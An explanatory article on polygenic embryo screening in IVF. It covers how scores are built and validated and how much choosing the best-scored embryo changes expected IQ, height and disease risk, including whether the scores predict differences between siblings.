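# Polygenic embryo screening: predictive models and irreversible decisions

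## What is polygenic embryo screening, and how does it rank embryos?

Polygenic embryo screening is a genetic test on embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Companies use it to estimate each embryo's chance of developing common diseases such as breast cancer or type 2 diabetes, and some also predict height and IQ. Prospective parents use the estimates to decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. An outcome is polygenic when hundreds or thousands of places in the genome each have a small effect on it. Environment and chance also affect these outcomes. Clinicians also call the test preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic conditions (PGT-P).

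Genomic Prediction, a company in New Jersey, reported the first clinical use of polygenic embryo screening in 2019. Three other American firms, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics, now sell similar services. Most of the diseases screened for appear in middle or old age, and the first children chosen this way are still in early childhood, so parents act on the ranking decades before anyone can check it. They cannot reverse the choice after a birth, or compare their child with the one another embryo would have become.

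### From egg retrieval to a frozen embryo

An IVF cycle begins with hormone injections that bring many eggs to maturity at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle under ultrasound guidance, and the laboratory fertilises them, often by injecting a single sperm into each mature egg. The embryos grow in culture for five to seven days until they become blastocysts, which are balls of more than 100 cells. Each blastocyst has an inner cell mass, from which the fetus develops, and an outer layer, the trophectoderm, which forms the placenta.

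At that point an embryologist removes a few cells for testing, usually five to eight from the outer layer, or about 5–8% of the embryo (Poli, Picchetta and colleagues, 2025, *Evidence-Based Reporting in Preimplantation Genetic Testing (PGT)*). Clinics used to take the sample earlier, when an embryo had only six to ten cells. Removing one or two cells took away 12–25% of the embryo, fewer embryos survived, and the tiny amount of DNA often gave no usable result. After the biopsy the laboratory freezes the embryos and analyses the cells. The clinic later thaws and transfers the chosen embryo, and the rest stay in storage until the parents use, donate or discard them.

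Polygenic screening works by choosing among embryos, so it matters that the number available falls at every step of a cycle. *Case Report* (2026) describes one cycle for a couple at risk of passing on an inherited eye disease. Doctors retrieved 11 eggs and obtained eight blastocysts, of which three had neither the family's disease variant nor a chromosomal abnormality. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 310 cycles at a hospital in Changsha, China, in which couples were trying to avoid passing on a single-gene disease. Only 55% of the cycles ended with three or more transferable embryos, even though these patients had good prospects.

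### How it differs from the older embryo tests

Clinics were testing embryos long before polygenic scores existed. The most common test, PGT-A, counts chromosomes. An embryo with an extra or missing chromosome (aneuploidy) almost always fails to implant or miscarries, though a few survive, including some with Down syndrome. There is strong evidence that the test predicts outcomes when every biopsied cell shows the same abnormality. Poli and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors transferred embryos without knowing their PGT-A results. None of the 102 abnormal embryos led to a live birth, while 202 of the 312 normal ones led to a continuing pregnancy or a delivery.

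PGT-M is for families who already know they carry a variant for a single-gene disorder such as cystic fibrosis. Doctors first used it in 1990, and laboratories now have protocols for more than 200 conditions, with accuracy above 99% and a misdiagnosis rate below 0.1%. A related test, PGT-SR, is for people who carry a chromosomal rearrangement.

Polygenic screening can use the same biopsied cells as PGT-M, but it only raises or lowers the estimated probability of a disease, while PGT-M can come close to a diagnosis. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024), a review backed by Europe's main society for reproductive medicine, compares the variants each test uses, a variant being a place in the DNA where people differ. The variants PGT-M targets are usually rare, sit inside a gene, alter a protein in a way biologists at least partly understand, and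 make the disease likely or even certain. The variants in a polygenic score are common and mostly lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Each one is associated with a slight change in risk, usually because it lies near an unidentified causal variant.

Some families have both kinds of risk for a common disease. *Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos* (Kumar, Im and colleagues, 2022) examined the embryos of a woman with a variant in the *BRCA1* gene that strongly raises the risk of breast cancer. Of the 20 embryos with normal chromosomes, 13 had inherited the variant. Nine of the 14 embryos with polygenic scores for breast cancer in the lower half of the range carried it, so parents who looked at the score alone could easily have transferred one of them. With both sources of risk combined, the predicted odds of disease differed 15-fold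 between the best and worst embryo, compared with 4.5-fold for *BRCA1* alone and 3-fold for the polygenic score alone.

### Where a polygenic score comes from

Polygenic embryo screening relies on genome-wide association studies. Researchers collect DNA and health records from many people, often hundreds of thousands, and read between 500,000 and a million variants in each person. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a computer can infer millions more from these. The researchers then test each variant separately to see whether people with more copies of it have a disease more often, or grow taller. Each test produces an effect size, and the effects are tiny. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the effect of one copy of a height-raising variant as on the order of 0.1 to 1 millimetre.

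A polygenic score adds these effects up. For an embryo with x₁ copies of variant 1, x₂ copies of variant 2 and so on,

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where each β is the weight for one copy of that variant, and each x is 0, 1 or 2, since a person inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent. Suppose a score uses just three variants, with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.08.

| Variant | Weight | Copies in embryo A | Contribution | Copies in embryo B | Contribution |
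|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Score | | | **0.25** | | **0.07** |

If the outcome is a disease, embryo B ranks ahead of embryo A. The weights for a disease are usually logarithms of odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of developing the disease divided by the chance of not developing it. A gap of 0.18 then means embryo A's odds are about 20% higher than embryo B's (e^0.18 ≈ 1.20).

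Variant 2 contributes the same amount to both embryos, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Across the genome, a parent who carries two identical copies at a given place passes that version to every embryo, so the embryos can differ only at places where at least one parent carries two different versions.

Real scores use more variants. Wang and colleagues used a score with 263 variants for breast cancer in East Asian women, and height scores use up to about 20,000. The formula is the same for any number of variants, and it has no terms for the environment or for variants that alter one another's effects.

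### In what sense this is machine learning

There is more than one way to set the weights. In the basic recipe, analysts take the effect sizes straight from the association study, drop variants that duplicate a neighbour or whose effects are too uncertain, and keep the cut-offs that predict best in a separate group of people. Other teams fit all the weights together in one model. Raben, Lello and colleagues (2021), in *From Genotype to Phenotype*, two of whom worked at Genomic Prediction, do this with penalised linear regression. They choose the weights that minimise

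½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first term is the prediction error, where yᵢ is person i's actual trait and the inner sum is that person's score. The second term penalizes every weight that differs from zero, so most of the million or so candidate variants get a weight of zero and between 100 and 20,000 remain. The researchers chose λ, the size of the penalty, by testing on people they had left out of the fitting. Most of their data came from UK Biobank, a research database with the DNA and health records of about half a million British volunteers.

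Researchers build polygenic predictors with ordinary machine learning. An algorithm adjusts thousands of parameters to fit data, and the researchers test the result on people whose data were not used for fitting. The predictor is usually a linear formula that a spreadsheet could evaluate. Raben and colleagues reported that neural networks had shown no consistent advantage over sparse linear methods in this field, and that the supply of data limited accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

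Companies nevertheless market the scores as AI. In an October 2025 press release, Nucleus Genomics (2025) called its Origin predictors open-weight AI models, a term used for chatbots whose parameters anyone can download. For a linear score, open weights amount to a table of variants with a weight for each. Geneticists were already sharing such tables. *ContIG* (2021), a paper on medical imaging, used 481 scores from a public catalogue, ranging from a single variant to several million. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, also told a general audience that Nucleus scans embryos with AI.

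### How researchers measure a score's accuracy

Researchers judge scores for continuous traits such as height by variance explained, the share of the differences between people that the score accounts for. It equals the square of the correlation between score and trait. Raben and colleagues reported correlations of 0.64 (about 41% of the variance) for height, 0.35 (12%) for body mass index, and 0.27 (7%) for years of education, a common stand-in for cognitive ability. For diseases, researchers apply variance explained to liability, an unobserved, continuous susceptibility, and assume that people above some threshold become ill.

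The more common measure for a disease is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who developed the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. Wang and colleagues put polygenic scores generally at 0.6 to 0.7.

Some published figures are higher than that, but they may reflect more than DNA. *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk* (Treff, Eccles and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by employees or founders of Genomic Prediction, lists 0.81 for coronary artery disease and 0.72 for type 2 diabetes. Both figures come from models that also include age and sex. Older people have more heart disease, so a model that includes age separates patients from healthy people far better than DNA alone can. Embryos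 from one couple are all the same age, so the part of the 0.81 that comes from age doesn't help in choosing among them. For heart attack, the paper lists 0.56 to 0.60 without age and sex. Type 1 diabetes, at 0.85 to 0.92, is a real exception, because a few variants in one immune-system region account for a large part of the risk.

Defenders of the scores argue that AUROC understates their value because it averages over everyone, while the scores are most useful at the extremes. Raben and colleagues found that people in the top 1% of scores for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, had about ten times the usual likelihood of having it. The defenders are right, and the scores help a couple who have an embryo in that range. But Capalbo and colleagues point out that if a disease affects 10% of people and a score identifies a group at three times that risk, 70% of the group will never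 get the disease, and most people who do get it will have scored below the cut-off.

Parents can't judge from either measure whether to believe a figure such as "18% lifetime risk". That depends on the score's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match observed rates. If the score is well calibrated, about 18 in 100 people in a large group with a predicted risk of 18% will develop the disease. A score can rank people well even if all its predicted risks are twice as high as they should be.

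### Reading a genome from a few cells

All these figures describe adults who gave blood or saliva. A biopsy of an embryo yields only five to eight cells, which contain far too little DNA to read directly, so the laboratory first copies it many times. *Aligning genotyping and copy number data in single trophectoderm biopsies for aneuploidy*, a 2024 laboratory study, reports success with 98% of 1,560 biopsies. But in the successful samples, an average of 18.6% of the places where the embryo had two different versions of the DNA showed only one, an error geneticists call allele drop-out. A score based on such data alone would be quite noisy.

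Laboratories can reconstruct most of an embryo's genome with the help of its parents' DNA. Apart from a few new mutations, an embryo inherits its genome from its parents in long stretches. Before a parent passes on a chromosome, the parent's two copies of it swap segments at a few places, several dozen across the whole genome, so each embryo receives a mix of the two. A laboratory that has fully sequenced both parents' genomes only needs to work out which segments the embryo received. Scattered and partly faulty readings from the embryo are enough, because each stretch contains thousands of them, and together they identify the parental copy it came from. A computer then fills in the rest from the parent's sequence.

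Kumar and colleagues, a team mainly from the testing companies MyOme and Natera, tried this on 110 embryos from ten couples. They sequenced the parents, reading each position about 30 times, and used a cheap genotyping chip for the embryos. They then used a statistical model to infer which parental segments each embryo had inherited, and reconstructed an average of 5.8 million sites per embryo. Each couple had a child from one of the embryos, so the researchers checked the method by comparing that embryo's reconstructed genome with the child's DNA.

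At the sites that matter for polygenic scores, the reconstruction matched the child's genome at 99.0–99.4% of positions for day-5 biopsies and at 97.2–99.1% in cycles with day-3 biopsies. Scores from embryo and child agreed closely (r² = 0.947). These results are good, but the direct check covered only ten of the 110 embryos, and the researchers had excluded positions where sequence quality was poor or the family's data conflicted. The method also cannot detect new mutations, which cause a substantial share of some early-onset conditions, including autism and intellectual disability.

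The biopsy adds another uncertainty. It takes cells from the future placenta, and in some embryos the cells are not all genetically alike. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, a February 2026 paper, raises the possibility that the sample does not match the inner cells that become the child. This is probably a minor worry for a polygenic score, since most such differences involve whole chromosomes or large pieces of them, which PGT-A looks for anyway.

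More recent methods need even less data from the embryo. Herasight's company post *ImputePGTA* describes a technique of the same name that reconstructs an embryo's genome from data left over from an ordinary PGT-A test. That test covers each position only 0.002 to 0.004 times on average, so nearly all the information comes from the parents' genomes. The post reports a correlation of 0.96 between reconstructed and true genotypes at variants that differ between the parents. It also reports an average error in the polygenic scores of 0.16 standard deviations, which can reverse the order of two embryos with close scores. These figures come from the seller and are based on only two embryos of the relevant type, though simulations and tests on a well-studied family gave similar results.

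Laboratories can thus read the genome of a five-day-old embryo about as well as a polygenic score requires. Even with a perfect readout, though, the score predicts only weakly who will fall ill. For breast cancer, its AUROC is about 0.63.

### From a score to a ranked list

A parent can't interpret a raw score of 0.25 on its own, so companies convert it to a percentile by comparing it with the scores of a reference population of similar ancestry. They then estimate how the odds of disease change with the score. Kumar and colleagues used logistic regression for this step, after calibrating the scores in UK Biobank. For women without a *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* variant, the odds of breast cancer rose by a factor of 1.6 for each standard deviation increase in the score.

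Suppose that a woman with an average score has a 12% lifetime risk. Her odds are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136. One standard deviation above the average, the odds become 0.136 × 1.6 = 0.218, a risk of 17.9%. One standard deviation below, they become 0.136 ÷ 1.6 = 0.085, a risk of 7.9%. If the starting figure of 12% comes from the wrong country, generation or family history, every embryo's estimated risk will be wrong, although their order stays the same. The starting figure also affects how much the risk differs between embryos. Kumar and colleagues found the largest odds ratios for vitiligo and type 1 diabetes, yet the absolute difference in risk between sibling embryos stayed under 10% because so few people get either disease.

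When embryos are screened for one disease, their risk scores are enough to rank them. When they are screened for a dozen, someone has to decide how to combine the scores, and Capalbo and colleagues describe several options. Parents can rule out embryos with a very high risk of any disease and choose randomly among the rest, or they can choose the embryo with the lowest average risk, with or without weighting the diseases by severity. Some companies do the weighting themselves and report a single health score. Parents can also treat the scores as information and let the embryologist choose by appearance, as clinics did before genetic tests.

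In the first published case, Treff and colleagues tested six embryos for a male couple who were using donated eggs and had relatives with heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and diabetes. The laboratory scored the embryos for 12 conditions and marked as "high risk" any embryo in the top 2% of its population. One embryo gave no result because its DNA failed to copy. The other five had normal chromosomes, but two were marked as high risk for breast cancer, at more than twice the average risk. The couple did not transfer any of the remaining three at that point, choosing to go through another IVF cycle first.

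### Companies, prices and uptake

Genomic Prediction, which sells its test as LifeView, announced the first baby from a polygenic ranking in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, from May 2026, describes Genomic Prediction's three competitors. Orchid, in Palo Alto, California, calculates only health risks. Herasight, with a laboratory in North Carolina, adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ to its disease scores, which cover 17 conditions according to its *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*. Nucleus Genomics, in New York, offers the widest range, including eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Nucleus also says it screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, CBS News reported on 3 December 2026 in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing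 says it helps parents*. Those are mostly single-gene disorders, so one Nucleus report can mix near-diagnostic results with weak predictions.

Nucleus Genomics (2025) launched its embryo software in June 2025 in partnership with Genomic Prediction. MyOme, the company behind much of the 2022 whole-genome study, has offered polygenic results to couples under research protocols.

Prices vary widely, and the packages are hard to compare. Nucleus charged $8,999 for up to 20 embryos in December 2025, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* (2025). The Daily Caller News Foundation put Orchid's price at around $12,500 for five embryos, and NPR found charges of as much as $50,000. IVF is a separate expense, and a single cycle in the United States costs tens of thousands of dollars (Live Science, 2026). Couples already having IVF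 because of infertility add only the price of the test, while fertile couples who start IVF in order to screen also take on the cost, physical burden and risks of treatment.

Few people have bought polygenic embryo screening so far. In 2024, Capalbo and colleagues put the number of couples who had used Genomic Prediction's screening in the low hundreds. Two years later, the companies that sell screening told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of children had been born. The number could rise quickly, because about 60% of American IVF cycles already include PGT-A. Herasight's technique has been tested in only a handful of families, but if it holds up in more, couples who have PGT-A will need only their clinic's existing data file and a DNA sample from each parent to have their embryos scored.

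## How much does choosing the best-scored embryo change the expected outcome?

Without polygenic screening, the embryologist usually chooses by appearance, which researchers treat as a random pick for height or later disease. The expected gain from screening is therefore the average difference in outcome between the best-scored embryo and a random embryo from the same couple. The first children born after screening are still young, so the published figures come from statistical models, which researchers have checked against the DNA, heights and health records of adults.

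### The gain in height or IQ

An embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random part, which depends on which half of each parent's DNA it inherits. If scores have variance V in the population, the average of two unrelated parents' scores has variance V/2. Embryos as a group vary as much as the population does, so the random part must supply the other V/2. Siblings' scores therefore have half the variance of unrelated people's scores, or about 71% (1/√2) of the standard deviation. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues checked this in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (2021) by simulating embryos from real genomes. The variance between siblings was 4% below the prediction for schizophrenia scores and 14% below it for Crohn's disease scores.

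All of a couple's embryos share the parental average, so it cancels out when they are compared. What remains is a matter of picking the highest of n random draws. If the draws come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest is on average 0.56 above the mean for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Call this number mₙ. For a trait with standard deviation σ and a score with correlation r to the trait,

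expected gain = σ × r × mₙ / √2

According to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*, a widely used public score predicts about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence, a correlation of 0.224. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so choosing the best-scored of five embryos instead of one at random gives an expected gain of 15 × 0.224 × 1.16 / 1.41, or about 2.8 IQ points. The 1.16 is the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution, and the 1.41 is √2, because siblings' scores have about half the variance of scores in the general population.

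*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) found a similar gain of about 2.5 IQ points with a slightly weaker score, and a gain of about 2.5 cm in height. The height gain is 40% of a standard deviation and the IQ gain only 15% because the height score was much more accurate, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains. Height scores have improved since. With the correlation of 0.64 that Raben and colleagues reported, choosing the best-scored of five embryos gives an expected gain of about 3.2 cm.

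| Embryos | mₙ | IQ gain, 5% of variance explained | IQ gain, correlation of 0.45 | Best minus worst, correlation of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 |

The expected gain is proportional to the correlation between the score and the trait, so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, and going from five to ten raises the gain by about a third. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, calculates that choosing among ten embryos with the best possible score would add about ten months of schooling, and that gaining another ten months would require choosing among 1,000.

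### Best against average, or best against worst

Company researchers now report correlations of about 0.45 for their strongest IQ scores, after correcting for the imprecision of short intelligence tests. With such a score, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of about 7 IQ points over a random embryo. The expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos is about 15 points, because the lowest is on average as far below the mean as the highest is above it. The 7-point figure is the better measure of what the test adds, because parents who skip screening would get a random embryo.

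The IQ figure that drew press attention in November 2026 could compare the best embryo with either the worst or the average. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reported that the company's model projected a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, and a Komando headline gave a 14-point gap "between your embryos". If the figure compares the best embryo with the worst, the formula implies a correlation of 0.44 between score and IQ, in line with what company researchers report. If it compares the best with the average, the correlation would have to be 0.88, and the score would explain 77% of the variance in IQ, far more than any published score does. The figure almost certainly compares the best with the worst, which puts the gain over a random embryo at about 7 points.

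Even a gain of 7 points depends on a generous estimate of accuracy. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* reports that the best scores predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. At that accuracy, the expected gain is about 4 points with five embryos and 5 with ten, before any loss of accuracy between siblings.

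Analysts also disagree about how far better data could raise the gain. *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, assumed that common variants explain 33% of the variance in intelligence and calculated a maximum gain of 9 IQ points from ten embryos. The Infinitesimal used 14%, an estimate from a large study of siblings, and calculated a maximum of 6. A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to 20% of the variance, which is more than the 14% estimate, probably because that estimate was not corrected for imprecise tests.

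### What happened in real families

Karavani and colleagues first tested the formula by simulating embryos from the DNA of 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples and 919 young Greek men. The average gains were close to the prediction, but individual couples varied widely. With ten embryos, the predicted gain in IQ ranged from about 1 to 7 points, depending on how much the couple's embryos differed.

One study took 28 large families, with almost ten adult children each on average, and treated the children as if they had been embryos in a single IVF cycle. On average across the families, the child with the highest height score was taller than the family average by about the predicted amount. The result varied between families. The difference was as much as 10 cm in some, but the top-scoring child was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the average sibling in five. The sample is small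 and the parents conceived naturally, but this is one of the few tests that uses the measured heights of real siblings.

Choosing the best-scored embryo gives a modest average gain, but the outcome remains uncertain. Karavani and colleagues modeled an optimistic case for IQ, in which the score and the parents' IQs together capture all the genetic influence. For a couple of average IQ choosing among ten embryos, they predicted an IQ of about 106 for the child, with a 95% range of 88 to 125. Without selection, the range was 73 to 127. The selected child would still have about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

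Parents who select for several traits at once gain less in each. If the traits are unrelated and have equal weight, the gain in each is divided by the square root of the number of traits. For a couple selecting on four traits, the expected gain of 2.8 IQ points from choosing among five embryos would fall to 1.4.

### From a score to a disease

A person either develops breast cancer or does not, so "2.8 points" has no direct equivalent for disease. Researchers instead use the liability threshold model. They assume that a person's liability, or susceptibility to the disease, is the sum of genetic and environmental influences, that it follows a normal distribution, and that people above a threshold become ill. For a disease that affects 5% of people, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

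Suppose a score explains 10% of the variance in liability, which Lencz and colleagues took to be about the limit for most common diseases in 2021. Its correlation with liability is then √0.10, or 0.316. If a couple with five embryos transfers the one with the lowest score, the same formula as before puts its expected liability 0.316 × 1.16 / 1.41 = 0.26 standard deviations below the average. The threshold is then 1.645 + 0.26 = 1.905 standard deviations above the embryo's expected liability. Selection also slightly narrows the standard deviation of possible liabilities, from 1 to 0.986, so the threshold is 1.905 / 0.986 = 1.93 of these narrower standard deviations above the expected liability. About 2.7% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so screening lowers the risk from 5% to about 2.7%.

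That result depends on taking the embryo with the lowest score. Lencz and colleagues also modelled a more cautious approach, in which parents rule out embryos with very high scores and choose at random among the rest. Doctors who use polygenic scores in adults also focus on high scorers, as Genomic Prediction did in the first published case. In the model, ruling out high scorers reduced relative risk by less than 10% with five embryos, a 2% cut-off and scores of current accuracy. For the 5% disease, at least 4.5% of the children would still become ill.

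Ruling out the highest scores achieves little because few embryos have them. In more than nine couples out of ten, none of the five embryos will be in the top 2%, so those couples choose at random. Lencz and colleagues found that the benefit grew as they widened the excluded group, and peaked when it covered the top 25–50% of scores.

In *What's the use?*, a commentary on the study, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) argued that well-informed parents have reason to decline screening, because they probably want to avoid disease but object to picking the "best" embryo, and only picking the best embryo does much good. This view of parents is a guess based on American attitudes to gene editing. A review by Capalbo and colleagues found that IVF patients and the public in the United States seemed positive about polygenic embryo screening. Parents may also see little difference between avoiding disease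 and choosing the embryo least likely to get it.

### Relative and absolute risk

A fall in risk from 5% to 2.7% is a relative risk reduction of 47%, measured as a share of the starting risk, and an absolute risk reduction of 2.3 percentage points. Dividing 100 by the absolute reduction gives the number of couples who would have to screen to prevent one case, about 43. The table repeats the calculation for a rarer and a more common disease, again with five embryos and a score that explains 10% of liability.

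| Starting risk | Risk after choosing the lowest score | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Couples screened per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44% | 56% | 0.56 points | about 180 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 47% | 2.3 points | about 43 |
| 20% | 13.2% | 34% | 6.8 points | about 15 |

Choosing the best-scored embryo gives a larger relative reduction in risk for rarer diseases, but a smaller absolute one. For schizophrenia, which affects about 1% of people, Lencz and colleagues calculated a relative reduction of 52% using a score that explained 8% of liability. This lowers a child's risk from about 1% to about 0.5%.

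Both figures are correct, and which one people emphasise tends to reflect their view of screening. Lencz and colleagues wrote of "substantial relative risk reductions" in their abstract, while Fletcher and colleagues described the same study as showing few benefits. Defenders of screening say that a small reduction can still be worth having if the outcome is terrible, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. This argument is fair for couples already having IVF but weaker for fertile couples, who would have to start treatment for a half-percentage-point reduction in schizophrenia risk.

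Couples with a family history of disease have the strongest case for screening. Lencz and colleagues modelled a disease with 5% prevalence in which one parent is affected, so that a random embryo has a 10% risk. Choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score out of five reduced this to 5.8%, close to the risk in the general population. That is a drop of 4.2 percentage points, nearly twice the drop for an average couple. Herasight, which sells embryo screening, likewise says its screening can make the most difference for families with a history of diabetes, heart disease or certain cancers.

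Parents can learn little from a relative risk reduction unless they know the starting risk. In *Genomics Goes Public* (2025), Nucleus Genomics said that couples with five embryos could expect a risk reduction of more than 50% in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. To halve the risk of type 2 diabetes, a score must explain about 16% of liability if the lifetime risk is 10%, and about 23% if it is 20%. Lencz and colleagues put US lifetime risk above 20%, and estimated that common variants together explain only 17% of liability to the disease. In 2024, Capalbo and colleagues put the accuracy of existing diabetes scores at about 9%. Scores have improved since then, but halving diabetes risk looks optimistic for American couples.

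Other published estimates are lower. Capalbo and colleagues describe a study by Turley and colleagues, who modelled nine diseases and found relative risk reductions of 15–35% for couples of European ancestry with ten embryos to choose from. The extra embryos should have increased the reductions, so the difference from the 50% that Lencz and colleagues found must come mostly from less accurate scores and more common diseases.

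Genomic Prediction's researchers avoided the threshold model by using nearly 12,000 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank with known health outcomes. They compared picking a sibling at random with picking the one with the better combined score for 11 diseases. The median relative risk reduction was 20%, ranging from almost nothing for melanoma to 47% for heart attack. When a later company study added nine more diseases, the median fell to about 8% and the heart attack reduction to about 22%. These results depend on fewer assumptions than the others, although the choice was between only two siblings.

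### Why a small shift can prevent many cases

The same technique adds fewer than three IQ points yet almost halves the risk of a disease, because a small shift can move a large share of affected people across the cutoff for diagnosis. Lencz and colleagues illustrate this with IQ. Suppose doctors call anyone with an IQ below 70 "affected", which covers about 2.3% of people. The normal curve falls steeply at its edges, so most of these people are close to the cutoff, and a third of them score between 67.5 and 70. If everyone gained 2.5 points, that third would cross the cutoff, and the number affected would fall by 33.5%.

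The value of a relative reduction in risk depends on how much crossing the diagnostic threshold changes a person's life. The Infinitesimal tests this with a body mass index of 40, the usual cut-off for severe obesity. In its simulation, choosing among ten embryos cut the number of people above the cut-off by almost 45%, but many of the prevented cases had only gone from an index of about 41 to about 40 and would have nearly all the same health problems. Cancer is different because a person either has a malignant tumour or does not. If cancer really develops only when liability crosses a threshold, a small reduction in liability prevents some cancers entirely.

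Schizophrenia may be closer to the first example. The newsletter cites a study by Bigdeli and colleagues in which polygenic scores fell steadily from patients with the narrowest diagnosis to those with milder, related conditions, which suggests a spectrum. The Infinitesimal then simulated people with the narrow diagnosis and replaced each with a sibling chosen by score, keeping the environment the same. With 10 to 20 embryos, the replacement had 30–40% of the original chance of the narrow diagnosis. But most of the replacements who did not have the narrow diagnosis were still in the top 5% of liability, where the simulation placed milder forms of the illness.

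On this view, screening for schizophrenia would mostly make the illness less severe. That could still matter a great deal to a family, since a milder disorder may let someone live independently instead of needing lifelong care. But parents who read "52% lower risk" probably imagine a different benefit. Lencz and colleagues also acknowledge this problem, noting that some diagnostic thresholds are partly arbitrary.

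### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that the chosen embryo will lead to a birth, but in the PGT-A trial described earlier, only about 65% of the embryos with normal chromosomes led to a continuing pregnancy or a delivery. If five embryos each have that chance, and the clinic transfers them in order of score, best first, until one succeeds, the expected IQ gain falls from 2.8 points to about 2.0. In the example of the 5% disease, the child's risk rises from 2.7% to about 3.2%. Both results are the same as for a couple with three embryos that are certain to succeed.

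Many couples don't have five embryos, and nearly half the cycles at the Changsha hospital ended with fewer than three transferable ones. With two embryos, the gain is 1.3 IQ points and the 5% risk falls only to 3.7%, and with one there is no choice to make. The problem worsens with age because the share of embryos with abnormal chromosomes rises from about 35% for women aged 35 to 60% at age 40, according to Karavani and colleagues. Older patients, who make up much of the demand for IVF, will often gain less than the advertised figures for five or ten embryos.

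Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among the Changsha embryos, by breast cancer score and by the standard grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10–12 points in score ranking. If those are percentile points, the difference is roughly what the formula gives for a choice between two embryos.

The models also assume that scores built from today's adults will work equally well for people who will reach middle age in the 2070s. Capalbo and colleagues think this is unlikely, because accuracy already varies with age and environment. Some of the diseases may also do less harm by then. If doctors become much better at preventing heart attacks, the absolute benefit of choosing an embryo with a low risk score for heart attacks will shrink even if the score stays accurate.

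Finally, the calculations assume that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between unrelated people. Lencz and colleagues call their results an upper bound partly for this reason. For a continuous trait, if the score's correlation with the trait is weaker among siblings, the gain shrinks by the same proportion. For the disease with 5% prevalence, if the score explained 5% of liability between siblings instead of 10%, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would reduce the risk to 3.3% rather than 2.7%.

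## Do the scores predict differences between siblings?

A couple's embryos are genetic siblings, so a score helps in choosing among them only if it predicts differences between siblings. The association studies that supply the weights mostly compare people from different families. Researchers test how much accuracy carries over by scoring adult siblings whose heights, test results and illnesses are already on record. Most disease scores lose little or no accuracy in these comparisons. Scores for intelligence and education lose more, with estimates ranging from about an eighth to a half.

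### What separates strangers but not siblings

An association study finds variants that are correlated with a trait, whatever the reason. Some of them affect the trait through the carrier's own body, which geneticists call a direct effect. Others get a weight in the score because the people who carry them tend to differ in other ways that affect the trait.

If a variant is common in a region where people smoke heavily, carriers will have more heart disease even if the variant does nothing, and it will look like a risk variant in the study. Researchers adjust for broad patterns of ancestry, which removes much of this problem but perhaps not all. Two siblings have the same ancestry and usually grew up in the same place, so this kind of false weight only adds noise to a comparison between them.

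Parents' genes can also affect children through the home, an effect known as genetic nurture. Parents with many variants linked to long schooling tend to stay in education longer, and they may earn more and read more to their children. The children inherit about half of each parent's variants and also grow up in that home. Among unrelated people, the score's accuracy therefore reflects both genes and upbringing. Siblings raised together share the upbringing, so comparing them leaves only the inherited difference.

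People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them. If tall people marry tall people, a child who inherits a height-raising variant from one parent is more likely than average to inherit others from the other parent. Because the study tests one variant at a time, its estimate for each variant includes part of the effect of the others. This inflation mostly disappears in comparisons between siblings, because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA.

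Polygenic scores should lose the most accuracy between siblings for traits that depend on upbringing and on the choice of partner. Scores for prostate cancer should lose less, because people rarely choose partners based on their risk of it and upbringing has little effect on it.

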